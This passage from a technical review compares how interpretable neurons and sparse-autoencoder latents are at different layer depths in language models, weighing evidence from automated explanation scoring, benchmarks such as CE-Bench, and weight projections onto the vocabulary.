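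Yun and colleagues provide evidence that later features are more complex, and their evidence doesn't rely on a language model's explanations. None of the unit-conversion factor's strongest activations match its description at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% do at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. In the earlier layers, the factor responds to parts of the pattern, such as parentheses and numbers. Other late factors respond to repeated stretches of text or to the openings of biographies, which SASC's three-word sequences can't show.

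According to Yun and colleagues, factors strong in early layers gradually fade as the network adds others. Because all layers share one dictionary, a late-layer average includes many of these faded factors. GPT-3 described one factor as names of sports teams at layer 0, sports teams at layer 7 and locations at layer 10. Some of the fall in SASC scores may come from such factors rather than from the complex ones that emerge late.

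### End-to-end dictionaries in GPT-2 small

A sparse autoencoder can learn directions that help to reconstruct a layer's activations but matter little to the rest of the network. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained dictionaries to preserve the model's output. They replaced a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and penalised any difference from the original output. In the version they scored, training also penalised differences in the activations of later layers. Their approach changes the dictionary but not the model or the scoring method, so it bears directly on whether the autoencoders are responsible for the shrinking advantage.

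Braun and colleagues compared these end-to-end dictionaries with ordinary ones at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They scored about 200 latents per dictionary. GPT-4 Turbo explained each latent from five strongly activating examples, and GPT-3.5 simulated its activations on 20 strongly activating examples. The simulation used no random texts, so the scores hardly penalise broad explanations.

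The dictionaries were compared twice, once matched by loss (how much the model's prediction error rises when the reconstruction replaces the activations) and once matched by L0. The table gives the end-to-end dictionary's mean score minus the ordinary one's, with 95% intervals.

| Layer | Matched on loss | Matched on L0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| 6 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
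| 10 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

For about the same loss, the ordinary dictionaries use roughly twice as many active latents. Their L0 is 73.5 versus 36.2 at layer 2, 69.4 versus 36.8 at layer 6, and 162.7 versus 70.2 at layer 10. The gains at layers 2 and 6 disappear when L0 is similar, which suggests that greater sparsity produced them.

At each of layers 6 and 10, both comparisons use the same end-to-end dictionary, so the two ordinary dictionaries can also be compared indirectly. At layer 6, the ordinary dictionary with an L0 of 42.8 scores about 0.11 higher than the one with an L0 of 69.4. At layer 10, reducing L0 from 162.7 to 74.9 barely changes the score. Greater sparsity seems to have made latents easier to describe in the middle of the network but not near its end.

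End-to-end training helped least at layer 10, where it should have helped most if ordinary training lowered scores mainly in late layers. This is only weak evidence that the late dictionaries don't cause the lower scores. The gain at layer 6 is 0.08 larger than at layer 10, with a margin of error about as large. Braun and colleagues also gave the penalty on later activations 50 times less weight at layer 10 than at layers 2 and 6, so the training differed between the layers being compared.

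They also found middle-layer latents with clear output effects. In the ordinary dictionary at layer 6, a cluster of 67 latents appears to favour words that open a new sentence or paragraph. One is active on full stops and line breaks in technical writing and favours words such as "Additionally", while another is active on full stops in baking recipes and favours words such as "Then". Such latents are therefore not confined to the last layers, but the cluster doesn't show whether they become more common with depth.

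The ordinary dictionaries also point to a possible problem with the Pythia-70M comparison. With a sparsity coefficient of 4, L0 was 18.4 at layer 2 and 69.4 at layer 6. With a coefficient of 6, it was 42.8 at layer 6 and 162.7 at layer 10. In both cases the same coefficient gave nearly four times as many active latents four layers later. One likely reason is that activations grow as each layer adds to the residual stream. If the activations and the latents' coefficients both grow by a factor s, the autoencoder's loss becomes

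s²(‖x − x̂‖² + (α/s)‖c‖₁)

and the sparsity penalty is in effect s times weaker. Cunningham and colleagues used one value of α for all six layers, so their late dictionaries may be much less sparse than their early ones. If lower sparsity reduces scores in Pythia-70M as it seems to at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, part of the latents' shrinking lead comes from the choice of α.

Braun and colleagues found a different fault in an ordinary dictionary at layer 10. On a map that places similar latents close together, one region holds 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and only two from the end-to-end one. The 593 share no obvious theme, but they all point away from the direction along which the layer's activations vary most. At positions after the first token, replacing the activations' component along that direction with values from other texts barely changed the model's output. These latents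 therefore partly represent variation that has little effect on the output. But they make up less than 2% of the dictionary's roughly 33,000 active latents, too few to lower its average score by much.

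## Dictionaries in Gemma 2 and newer models: low first layers, flat or peaked profiles

Paulo and colleagues scored dictionary latents across Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and found the lowest scores in the earliest layers. After the first few layers, scores stayed roughly constant. A separate benchmark found that scores peaked in the middle layers of a smaller Gemma model. Neither result comes from simulation scoring, so the difference from the falling profiles in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 XL may be due to the scoring method as much as to the models.

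### Detection and fuzzing scores in Gemma 2 9B

The flat profile comes from residual-stream dictionaries with about 131,000 latents per layer. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them by detection and fuzzing. The activating passages came equally from every tenth of a latent's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. In top-and-random scoring, by contrast, the strongest activations largely determine the score.

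Small differences between two layers mean little in this profile. Among the latents that Paulo and colleagues used for testing, the middle half of detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85. If scores vary as much within a single layer, the medians of two identical layers with 300 latents each could differ by about 0.03 by chance. A fall of 0.1 would stand out from that chance variation and be large compared with the 0.23 gap between random and real explanations.

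The low scores in the first layers are surprising if many early latents respond to particular tokens whatever the context, as EleutherAI found in GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues explain some latents active on a randomly chosen sentence, including three from layer 0. One responds to adjectives such as "experienced" and "skilled", and its explanation scores 0.88 on detection and 0.83 on fuzzing. The other two have vague explanations, one about nouns for sports, social groups and objects, and the other about nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts. Their fuzzing scores are 0.57 and 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

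These two latents may respond to a mixed set of tokens with no shared meaning, in which case the explainer chose a category broad enough to cover them all. A list of the tokens might have scored better, but the explainer's instructions are to summarise patterns and not to focus on giving examples of important tokens. Spelling patterns would cause a similar problem. *From Input to Output* (2026), a study of Gemma dictionaries, describes layer 0 latents as often capturing fragments of words, capitalisation or punctuation. If this explains the low scores in the first layers, a different prompt could raise them.

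Evidence from another model family suggests that poor dictionaries are not the reason for the first layers' low scores. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and measured how well the model performed when the dictionaries' reconstructions replaced its activations. The dictionaries for layers 0 and 1 preserved most of the performance. Those for layers 2 to 4 did much worse, and results gradually improved from layer 5 to the last layer. Some of that improvement may be because an error in a late layer has fewer layers left to disrupt. If Gemma 2 9B is similar, its layer 0 dictionary reconstructs activations well and still contains latents that are hard to describe.

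The profile also leaves out rare latents. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations on 10 million tokens, split into stretches of 256 tokens. On average, 30% of a layer's latents activated no more than 200 times, and 15% never activated. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionaries, only 5% never activated. Latents that need a long stretch of text to activate are therefore more likely to be missing. If these are concentrated in late layers, the flat profile omits some of the late latents that are hardest to explain.

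A flat profile for latents is consistent with the decline that Bills and colleagues found for neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, neurons had median scores of only 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection, even when Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 most active on a token. These medians combine different layers, and scores so close to 0.5 would leave little room for a decline to show.

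### The examples shown to the explainer

The choice of examples can reverse the order of two latents from different depths. Paulo and colleagues discuss one latent from layer 8 and one from layer 32, each of which they had explained twice. One explanation used only the strongest activations, and the other used a random sample of all activations. The detection scores were:

| Latent | Explained from strongest activations | Explained from all activations |
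| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8, "buffer" and similar words | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Layer 32, food and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The layer 8 latent also activates on "buff" and "Buffy", which the explanation based on the strongest activations left out. For the layer 32 latent, the explainer missed the theme of food when given the wider sample and described prepositions and articles instead. If these two latents were typical of their layers, scores would rise with depth when the explainer was given only the strongest activations and fall when it was given the wider sample.

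These examples are hand-picked, and the average effect is much smaller. Over the whole test set, sampling from all activations raised the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74 and the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. These figures combine latents from different layers, so the gain could still vary with depth. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 only fragments that strongly activated the latent. If early latents tend to resemble the "buffer" latent and late ones the food latent, this choice would have lowered the early scores in Pythia-70M and raised the late ones, so it wouldn't explain the decline they found.

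### Scorers that order latents differently

Paulo and colleagues found that simulation agreed better with fuzzing than with detection across 800 explanations. They took these explanations from only four layers of Gemma 2 9B and calculated the correlations over all four together. Scores can also differ greatly between methods within a single layer, as they do for the latents for web addresses and for linking verbs, both from layer 8.

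Two latents from different layers show how the choice of scorer could change the ranking of layers. Embedding scoring uses a small model to convert the explanation and each passage into vectors, then measures how reliably activating passages lie closer to the explanation than inactive ones do. Its scores have a rank correlation of only 0.28 with simulation scores. A layer 16 latent for words that connect clauses or indicate movement scores 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of its activating passages mention movement, but the simulator predicts activity on the wrong verbs and prepositions. A layer 24 latent for logical operators and conjunctions scores 0.43 on embedding and 0.73 on simulation, because the simulator correctly identifies words such as "plus" in passages that have little to do with logic as a topic.

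If all latents in layers 16 and 24 were like these two, scores would rise between the layers under simulation and fall under embedding. Real layers contain a mixture, and differences between scorers on individual latents can cancel out in a layer's average. Two scorers would order the layers differently only if latents that score higher under one of them were more common at some depths. Paulo and colleagues don't test this for simulation, so the idea that the flat profile might fall under simulation scoring is only an inference. Their intervention scores, which concern a latent's effect on the output, are higher in later layers.

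Some of the disagreement comes from simulator errors. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, the median simulation score rose from 0.29 to 0.33, while the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76. On the 100 latents that both models scored, the correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38. If latents in later layers were harder to simulate, a weak simulator could therefore produce a decline in simulation scores with depth that detection or fuzzing wouldn't show.

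Human judgments give little reason to trust detection over simulation. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted their activating texts, 700 texts in all. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The Gemma profile is also flat under fuzzing, which matched the ratings best. But the raters, like the scorers, judged only how well an explanation fits the texts they saw.

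### Random negatives and missing context

These tests draw their inactive passages at random, so they share the leniency of top-and-random scoring towards explanations that name the right word but omit the context. Consider an invented latent that activates on one word in one unusual context, with an explanation that mentions only the word. If the word makes up 1% of all tokens, a random 32-token passage contains it with probability

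1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.275

A detection scorer that follows the explanation accepts every activating passage but also 27.5% of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. In fuzzing, if one random token is marked in each inactive passage, that token is the word in question only 1% of the time, so the balanced accuracy is 0.995. The table also includes a rarer word and a harder test, in which every inactive passage contains the word in some other context.

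| Test | Word is 1% of tokens | Word is 0.01% of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection with random passages | 0.862 | 0.998 |
| Fuzzing with random marked tokens | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Detection with passages that contain the word | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An explanation that names only a common word loses points on detection but almost none on fuzzing. If the word is rare, the explanation loses no points on either test for leaving out the context. The harder test reveals the omission whether the word is common or rare, because the scorer accepts every passage.

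Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text. Paulo and colleagues point out that random negatives therefore can't show whether a latent responds to a token in general or only in a specific context. They suggest using latents with similar directions to find harder negatives, and cite earlier work in which many explanations didn't distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific.

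Harder negatives might turn the flat Gemma profile into a falling one if late latents depend more on context and their explanations often leave it out. If the explanations describe the context correctly, the profile would stay flat. The published scores are compatible with both possibilities.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) provides some evidence about the effect of context without relying on explanations. It compares the latents active on a noun in a sentence like "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after an adjective is added, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically 20% to 60% of the original latents switched off, and the share often rose with depth. Some dictionaries fix the number of latents that can be active at once, so new ones must displace old ones, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 dictionaries without that limit.

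Bolik and colleagues then scored explanations of the latents that switched off, using random inactive passages as negatives. These latents demonstrably depend on context, but they tended to score only slightly lower than the ones that stayed active, and the averages were mostly within each other's error bars. Random negatives would produce this result even if the explanations ignored the context. Bolik and colleagues treat the difference as weak evidence that current explanations are worse at describing the latents that switch off.

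An explanation can also do well on existing activating passages and fail on new ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether a latent activates on newly generated texts that should activate it. Eight of the latents in one experiment had explanation scores above 0.9, yet none of their generated texts activated them. For three of the eight, this may be because the relevant words came at the very start of the text. The study also shows latents with explanation scores of 0.6 or less that reliably activate on generated texts and look interpretable to a reader. So low scores in a layer don't prove that its latents lack a clear meaning.

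The 32-token passages also miss patterns that depend on longer text. Paulo and colleagues found that moderately shorter or longer passages didn't change the scores significantly, but they didn't compare them by layer. A few late latents that need a whole paragraph would hardly change the overall median. If there were many more, enough to lower a late layer's median, the flat profile would understate how well longer passages could explain the late layers.

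### A peak in the middle of Gemma 2 2B

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) found the highest scores in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B with a method that uses no explanations. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. In each pair, one story portrays an extreme form of the subject and the other its opposite. For "computer", one story describes a machine that solves enormous problems in parallel, and the other describes a device that can't add two numbers.

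For each latent i, V₁ᵢ and V₂ᵢ are its average activations over all tokens of the two stories, and Aᵢ is the average of V₁ᵢ + V₂ᵢ over all 5,000 pairs. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of a dictionary is

C = maxᵢ |V₁ᵢ − V₂ᵢ|

I = maxᵢ |V₁ᵢ + V₂ᵢ − Aᵢ|

score = C + I − 0.25·S

The contrastive score C is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. The independence score I is high if some latent responds to this subject much more or much less than usual. S is a sparsity penalty, apparently larger when more latents are active.

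The depth comparison used dictionaries with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection, at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Layers 10 and 15 scored highest, and Gulko and colleagues suggest that researchers look for interpretable latents in the middle of a network.

Their score measures something quite different from a depth profile of explanation scores, because one latent determines C and one determines I for each pair of stories. A layer with a few very responsive latents and thousands of obscure ones could therefore score higher than a layer where nearly every latent has a clear meaning. Gulko and colleagues chose the maximum because most latents respond weakly to any given subject. When they averaged over latents instead, the rank correlation with SAEBench's explanation scores fell from 0.71 to 0.58.

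Averaging over all the tokens of a story probably also favours the middle layers. A latent that activates on a single word, even if it is easy to describe, contributes much less to a story's average than one that stays active throughout a passage about computing. If the middle layers contain more latents that follow a topic, these layers would score highest on this benchmark even if their latents were no easier to explain.

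The agreement with SAEBench gives little evidence about depth. Gulko and colleagues chose the factor 0.25 to maximise this agreement, apparently on the same 48 dictionaries for which they report it. Of those 48, 46 come from the comparisons of dictionary designs and sizes, and all 46 are from layer 12. The six dictionaries in the depth comparison are from a separate set without SAEBench scores, so it is unknown whether SAEBench would also rank layers 10 and 15 highest.

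The rescaling step is also unclear. The paper describes min-max normalising the differences before taking the maximum. If this were done separately for each list of differences, every maximum would be exactly 1, but the scores in the "computer" example are about 109 and 196. How the rescaling treats different layers matters because activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth. But this growth would favour the last layers, so it can't by itself explain a peak in the middle.

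Gulko and colleagues also acknowledge that their stories are synthetic narratives in the style of a single language model. A latent for program code or legal citations is unlikely to respond to such stories. If these latents are more common at some depths, the choice of text could shift the depth at which scores peak. Gulko and colleagues recommend reporting several measures.

### Scores for newer dictionaries

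Several newer evaluations test only one layer per model, so they can compare dictionary designs but not depths. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used SAEBench's method to score explanations for 90 dictionaries that varied in design and sparsity. Each came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 17 of Qwen 2.5 3B or layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. These layers are all near the middle of their models, and any difference in scores between them could come from the model rather than the depth.

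Results from one layer can also depend on how the dictionary handles a few dominant patterns in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this in a middle layer of eight models, comparing standard dictionaries with ones that route the activations' main direction of variation around the dictionary. For the most important latents, this bypass raised explanation scores in GPT-2, three Pythia models, Qwen 2.5 7B and, slightly, Gemma 2 9B, but lowered them in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Braun and colleagues found latents tied to such a direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. If the direction's influence varies with depth, the same training method could affect scores more in some layers of a model than in others.

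Bolik and colleagues scored latents at several depths in a wider range of models, including five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million to 27 billion parameters), GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. As a control for the latents that switched off, they drew up to 100 random latents at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of a model's depth. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations and then judged which passages activate the latent, again with random passages as negatives. They compare the groups of latents and don't claim any trend with depth.

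This design could reveal a large decline but not the low scores that Paulo and colleagues found in the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B. A depth of 25% corresponds to about layer 10 in that model, well past those layers. The samples are also small. If scores vary as much as they do in Gemma 2 9B, the difference between two averages of 100 latents has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05.

Newer public dictionaries allow a cleaner comparison between layers because their sparsity varies less with depth than that of the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, and each dictionary keeps only the 50 or 100 largest activations on each token. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), an audit of existing explanations across languages and rewordings, uses dictionaries with an L0 between 10 and 20 at every layer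 of Gemma 3 27B. Researchers could use dictionaries like these to score explanations at every layer against both random passages and passages that contain the same words in other contexts.

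## What units respond to and do at each depth

Most of the depth profiles so far rely on a language model to write and apply descriptions of units. Researchers have also compared layers without automated explanations, by reading the texts that activate a unit, counting the tokens that trigger it, or inspecting its weights. Their results are relevant to the common view that early layers of a transformer handle tokens, middle layers handle abstract concepts and late layers predict the next token. If this view is right, the units themselves change with depth, and their scores could change as a result.

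### A preliminary picture from hand-picked neurons

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored models with 16 to 64 layers and gave what they call a "very preliminary" account of how MLP neurons differ with depth. In early layers, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. One middle-layer neuron activates on numbers only when they count people. A neuron in the last layer activates on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers" one token at a time.

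These examples come from models with SoLU, an activation function that Elhage and colleagues designed to make neurons easier to interpret. They had made almost no progress interpreting early MLP neurons in ordinary models. This is surprising because the best automated scores in GPT-2 XL are mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues may have used a stricter standard than automated scoring, since Huang and colleagues' audit found large errors in high-scoring explanations.

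Elhage and colleagues also ran a blinded test on 660 neurons, including 60 from each of five ordinary models with 1 to 64 layers. Three of the authors spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. About 35% of the neurons in the ordinary models passed. The 64-layer model did about as well as the others, at 33%, whereas OpenAI's automated scores dropped sharply as models grew. But with 60 neurons per model in the blinded test, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The test's results are also broken down by model size rather than by layer, so they don't show how interpretability changes with depth within a model.

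### Patterns that people found in each layer

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared the patterns that activate MLP neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. The student noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of them and labelled each one "shallow", such as a repeated phrase, or "semantic", such as a shared topic.

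Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. A neuron in layer 1 activates on texts that end with "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 combines both types by activating on texts about the military that end with "base" or "bases". A neuron in layer 16 activates on texts about television shows.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, including those in the last layers, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. However, the test was lenient, because a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts and the students saw no texts on which the neuron was inactive. They found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so a one-sentence explanation would often have left something out.

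Geva and colleagues checked the trend without human judges on 1,600 neurons, 100 per layer. They deleted the last token from each of a neuron's 50 most activating texts and measured how much the activation changed. It changed less in upper layers, as expected if upper neurons depend less on the current token. This agrees with the result in GPT-2 XL, where the token lookup table's scores fall with depth.

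### Neurons for single tokens and positions

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for token detectors in Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, so each is either active or exactly zero, and a program can count activations without human judgment. A neuron counted as a token detector if, for some group of one to five tokens, it was active on at least 95% of the occurrences of each token and the group accounted for at least 95% of its activations. A neuron that activates on "stop" only after "don't" would fail, because it is inactive on most occurrences of "stop".

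The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Most cover variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". They are a small minority, since each layer of that model has more than 35,000 neurons. A substantial proportion of the active neurons in the lower half of the largest models meet a looser condition, in which five or fewer tokens account for nearly all of a neuron's activations, even if those tokens don't always trigger it. Voita and colleagues looked for detectors only in the lower half, so their counts don't show how rare detectors are in late layers.

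Voita and colleagues found many neurons that never activated across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were inactive. Nearly all the inactive neurons were in the first half of the network. They suggest that early layers encode a limited number of shallow patterns, so a large model has enough neurons to reserve some for single patterns, while later layers encode far more concepts than they have neurons.

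If so, late neurons would have to respond to several concepts each, and their scores could fall even if every concept were easy to describe. Dictionary latents are meant to separate such concepts, and their scores stay flat with depth in Gemma 2 9B, which fits this explanation. However, the falling neuron scores come from a different model, GPT-2 XL.

The 350-million-parameter OPT model lacks the depth pattern that every other model in the family shows. It has no permanently inactive neurons, and small groups of tokens don't account for its neurons' activations. Unlike the other OPT models, it normalises the residual stream after each attention or MLP block rather than before, so a detail of the architecture can remove the pattern.

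Some early neurons respond to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons each respond to a different set of positions and together cover all 2,048. A description such as "active every few hundred tokens" might be accurate, but an explainer couldn't write it, and a simulator couldn't use it, without knowing where a passage came from in the longer text.

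### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 medium models that differ only in their random starting weights. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four models whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if this correlation, averaged over the four models, exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 qualified.

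After inspecting many of these by hand, they wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token as positive or negative, for example according to whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label accounts for:

1 − [(1 − β)σ²(a | negative) + βσ²(a | positive)] / σ²(a)

where a is the neuron's activation and β is the share of positive tokens. This is the square of the correlation that a lookup table would get with just two entries, one for positive and one for negative tokens. The tests and manual inspection gave these families:

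| Family | What the neuron responds to | Where in the 24 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unigram | One word or word fragment | Mostly the first two layers |
| Position | Place in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous token | The token before the current one | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | Plurals, negation, verb forms | No particular part |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as medical text | No range given |

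Universal neurons make up only about 1% of the model's neurons and usually have clear interpretations, so the table can't show what a typical neuron in each layer does. Gurnee and colleagues also found semantic neurons hard to test for automatically and probably missed many. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), examined five more GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal later in training. Late layers therefore also contain neurons that training produces reliably. Removing first-layer universal neurons changed the output disproportionately, though any change in that layer passes through every later one.

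### Projecting a unit's direction onto the vocabulary

A unit's weights can show which next tokens it favours, without any example texts. When an MLP neuron has activation a, it adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its vector of output weights. At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to w gives

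u = W_U w

which has one entry per token. If an entry is positive, the neuron raises that token's score when it is active, and if it is negative, the neuron lowers it. For a dictionary latent, w is the latent's direction. Cunningham and colleagues used this projection on their closing-parenthesis latent.

Gurnee and colleagues classify thousands of neurons at once using the distribution of the entries of u. Skew shows whether the extreme entries are mainly positive or negative. Kurtosis is high when a few entries are far from the rest, and it is 3 for a bell curve. An invented vocabulary of 1,000 tokens shows how these measures separate different kinds of neuron.

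| Type of neuron | Effect on tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | +1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | −1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +1 for half, −1 for half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

High kurtosis shows only that a few tokens stand out, and these could be unrelated, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the tokens share a property. One neuron raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly used as years, and another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

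The projection leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is least reliable for early units. It can also miss effects in the last layer. The network normalises the residual vector before applying W_U:

p = softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x))

One last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium has large weights, but its projection has the lowest variance of any neuron in the model. It writes in a direction that has almost no effect through W_U. This increases the standard deviation of x, which LayerNorm divides by, so all the scores shrink. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less certain. For example, a token with a score of 4 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one with a score of 2, but only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely if normalisation halves both scores. Gurnee and colleagues mostly observed this effect when they fixed the neuron at high activations, though in some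 cases a higher activation made the model more certain.

### Prediction and suppression in late layers

In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern, although they use separate matrices to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. This is an important check because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, which might have produced the pattern by itself.

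Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the same classification to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most numerous at about 85% of a model's depth. In the Phi models, they reached nearly 15% of a layer's neurons, and suppression neurons reached 25%. These densities are five to eight times those in GPT-2, which implies that the two types together make up only about 5% to 8% of a GPT-2 layer's neurons. Most late GPT-2 neurons don't have a clear effect on a small set of tokens, at least by this test.

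Geva and colleagues found a similar change at a similar depth. They projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the next token in the text that activated the neuron most. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and then rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The two tokens still usually differed in late layers, though the test is strict because it requires an exact match from a vocabulary of about 270,000.

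Lad and colleagues combine the neuron counts with experiments in which they removed one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers. Changing the first layer ruined the predictions, while changing a middle layer usually did little harm. They propose four stages: joining tokens into words and names, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the predictions by removing what is no longer useful. A later conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, keeps the four stages as a hypothesis.

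The removal experiments show which layers the model can do without, but not what their units represent. Lad and colleagues rely on other evidence for that, such as early attention heads concentrating on the previous five tokens. They warn that stages overlap and that averaging over many tokens can hide differences between token types.

Late neurons also seem to work in groups. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token was the suffix "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one. If each neuron carries part of the evidence plus some error, even a correct description such as "the next token is likely to be 'ing'" would predict one neuron's activations imperfectly. Scores could then be low in late layers even if the descriptions are correct.

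### Dictionary latents judged by their weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extended the weight-based test to dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test a latent's output, they projected the direction it adds to the residual stream onto the unembedding matrix. To test its input, they compared the direction that determines when it is active with the input token embeddings.

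A latent passes if the tokens with the highest values form a coherent group on three measures. The top ten must have similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and the values among the top 100 must be concentrated on a few tokens. For the output side, Liu and Deng set the threshold for each measure at its median in the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and applied it to all layers. The share of latents that passes depends on this choice, but its pattern across layers hardly changed when they used thresholds between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

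The results differed between the two model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers pass the output-side test, but the share that pass rises steadily to over 50% in the last layer. The share that pass the input-side test is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. This supports the idea that early layers recognize tokens and late layers predict tokens.

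In the two Gemma models, the output-side share is high in early layers, falls in the middle and rises again. It averages 24% in one model and 26% in the other. The input-side share follows a similar U-shape. Like GPT-2, Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, and the input and output directions of its latents are closely aligned, so the two projections largely measure the same thing. An early Gemma latent that recognises a word can therefore look like one that predicts it.

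Liu and Deng validated the test in two ways. First, they had a larger Llama model judge the token groups without seeing the test's results, and its judgments closely matched those results (Cohen's κ averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Second, they removed 100 passing latents per layer, one at a time, and measured how much the score of each latent's top token changed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger for the passing latent than for a comparable latent that failed the test.

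Because the test uses a spelling measure, a latent can have a clear meaning and still fail. A latent that favours the names of colours would do worse than one that favours "trust", "Trust" and "distrust", although both can be described in one line. Failing the test shows only that a latent isn't closely tied to a group of similar tokens.

Many latents that fail the token test seem to influence attention. Liu and Deng projected latents onto the weights that determine which positions the next layer's attention heads draw information from. In Gemma 2, this influence was strongest in the middle layers, where the fewest latents pass the test. Removing latents with a specialised attention role changed the affected attention pattern far more than removing comparable latents. The number of these specialised latents in Gemma 2 also rises and falls every two layers, which matches the model's alternation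 between local and full attention. If explanation scores vary in the same way, a profile that samples every second layer would miss the variation.

### Mixed layers and the difficulty of abstract units

The early and late stages of the three-stage picture have the best support. Studies using different methods have found token neurons concentrated in early layers and units with clear effects on the next token concentrated in late ones. The middle stage is less distinct. Its units often match neither an input token nor a predicted one, but they aren't necessarily abstract, since some may mainly direct attention. Abstract units also appear in later layers, and in Geva and colleagues' model semantic patterns continue to the last layer.

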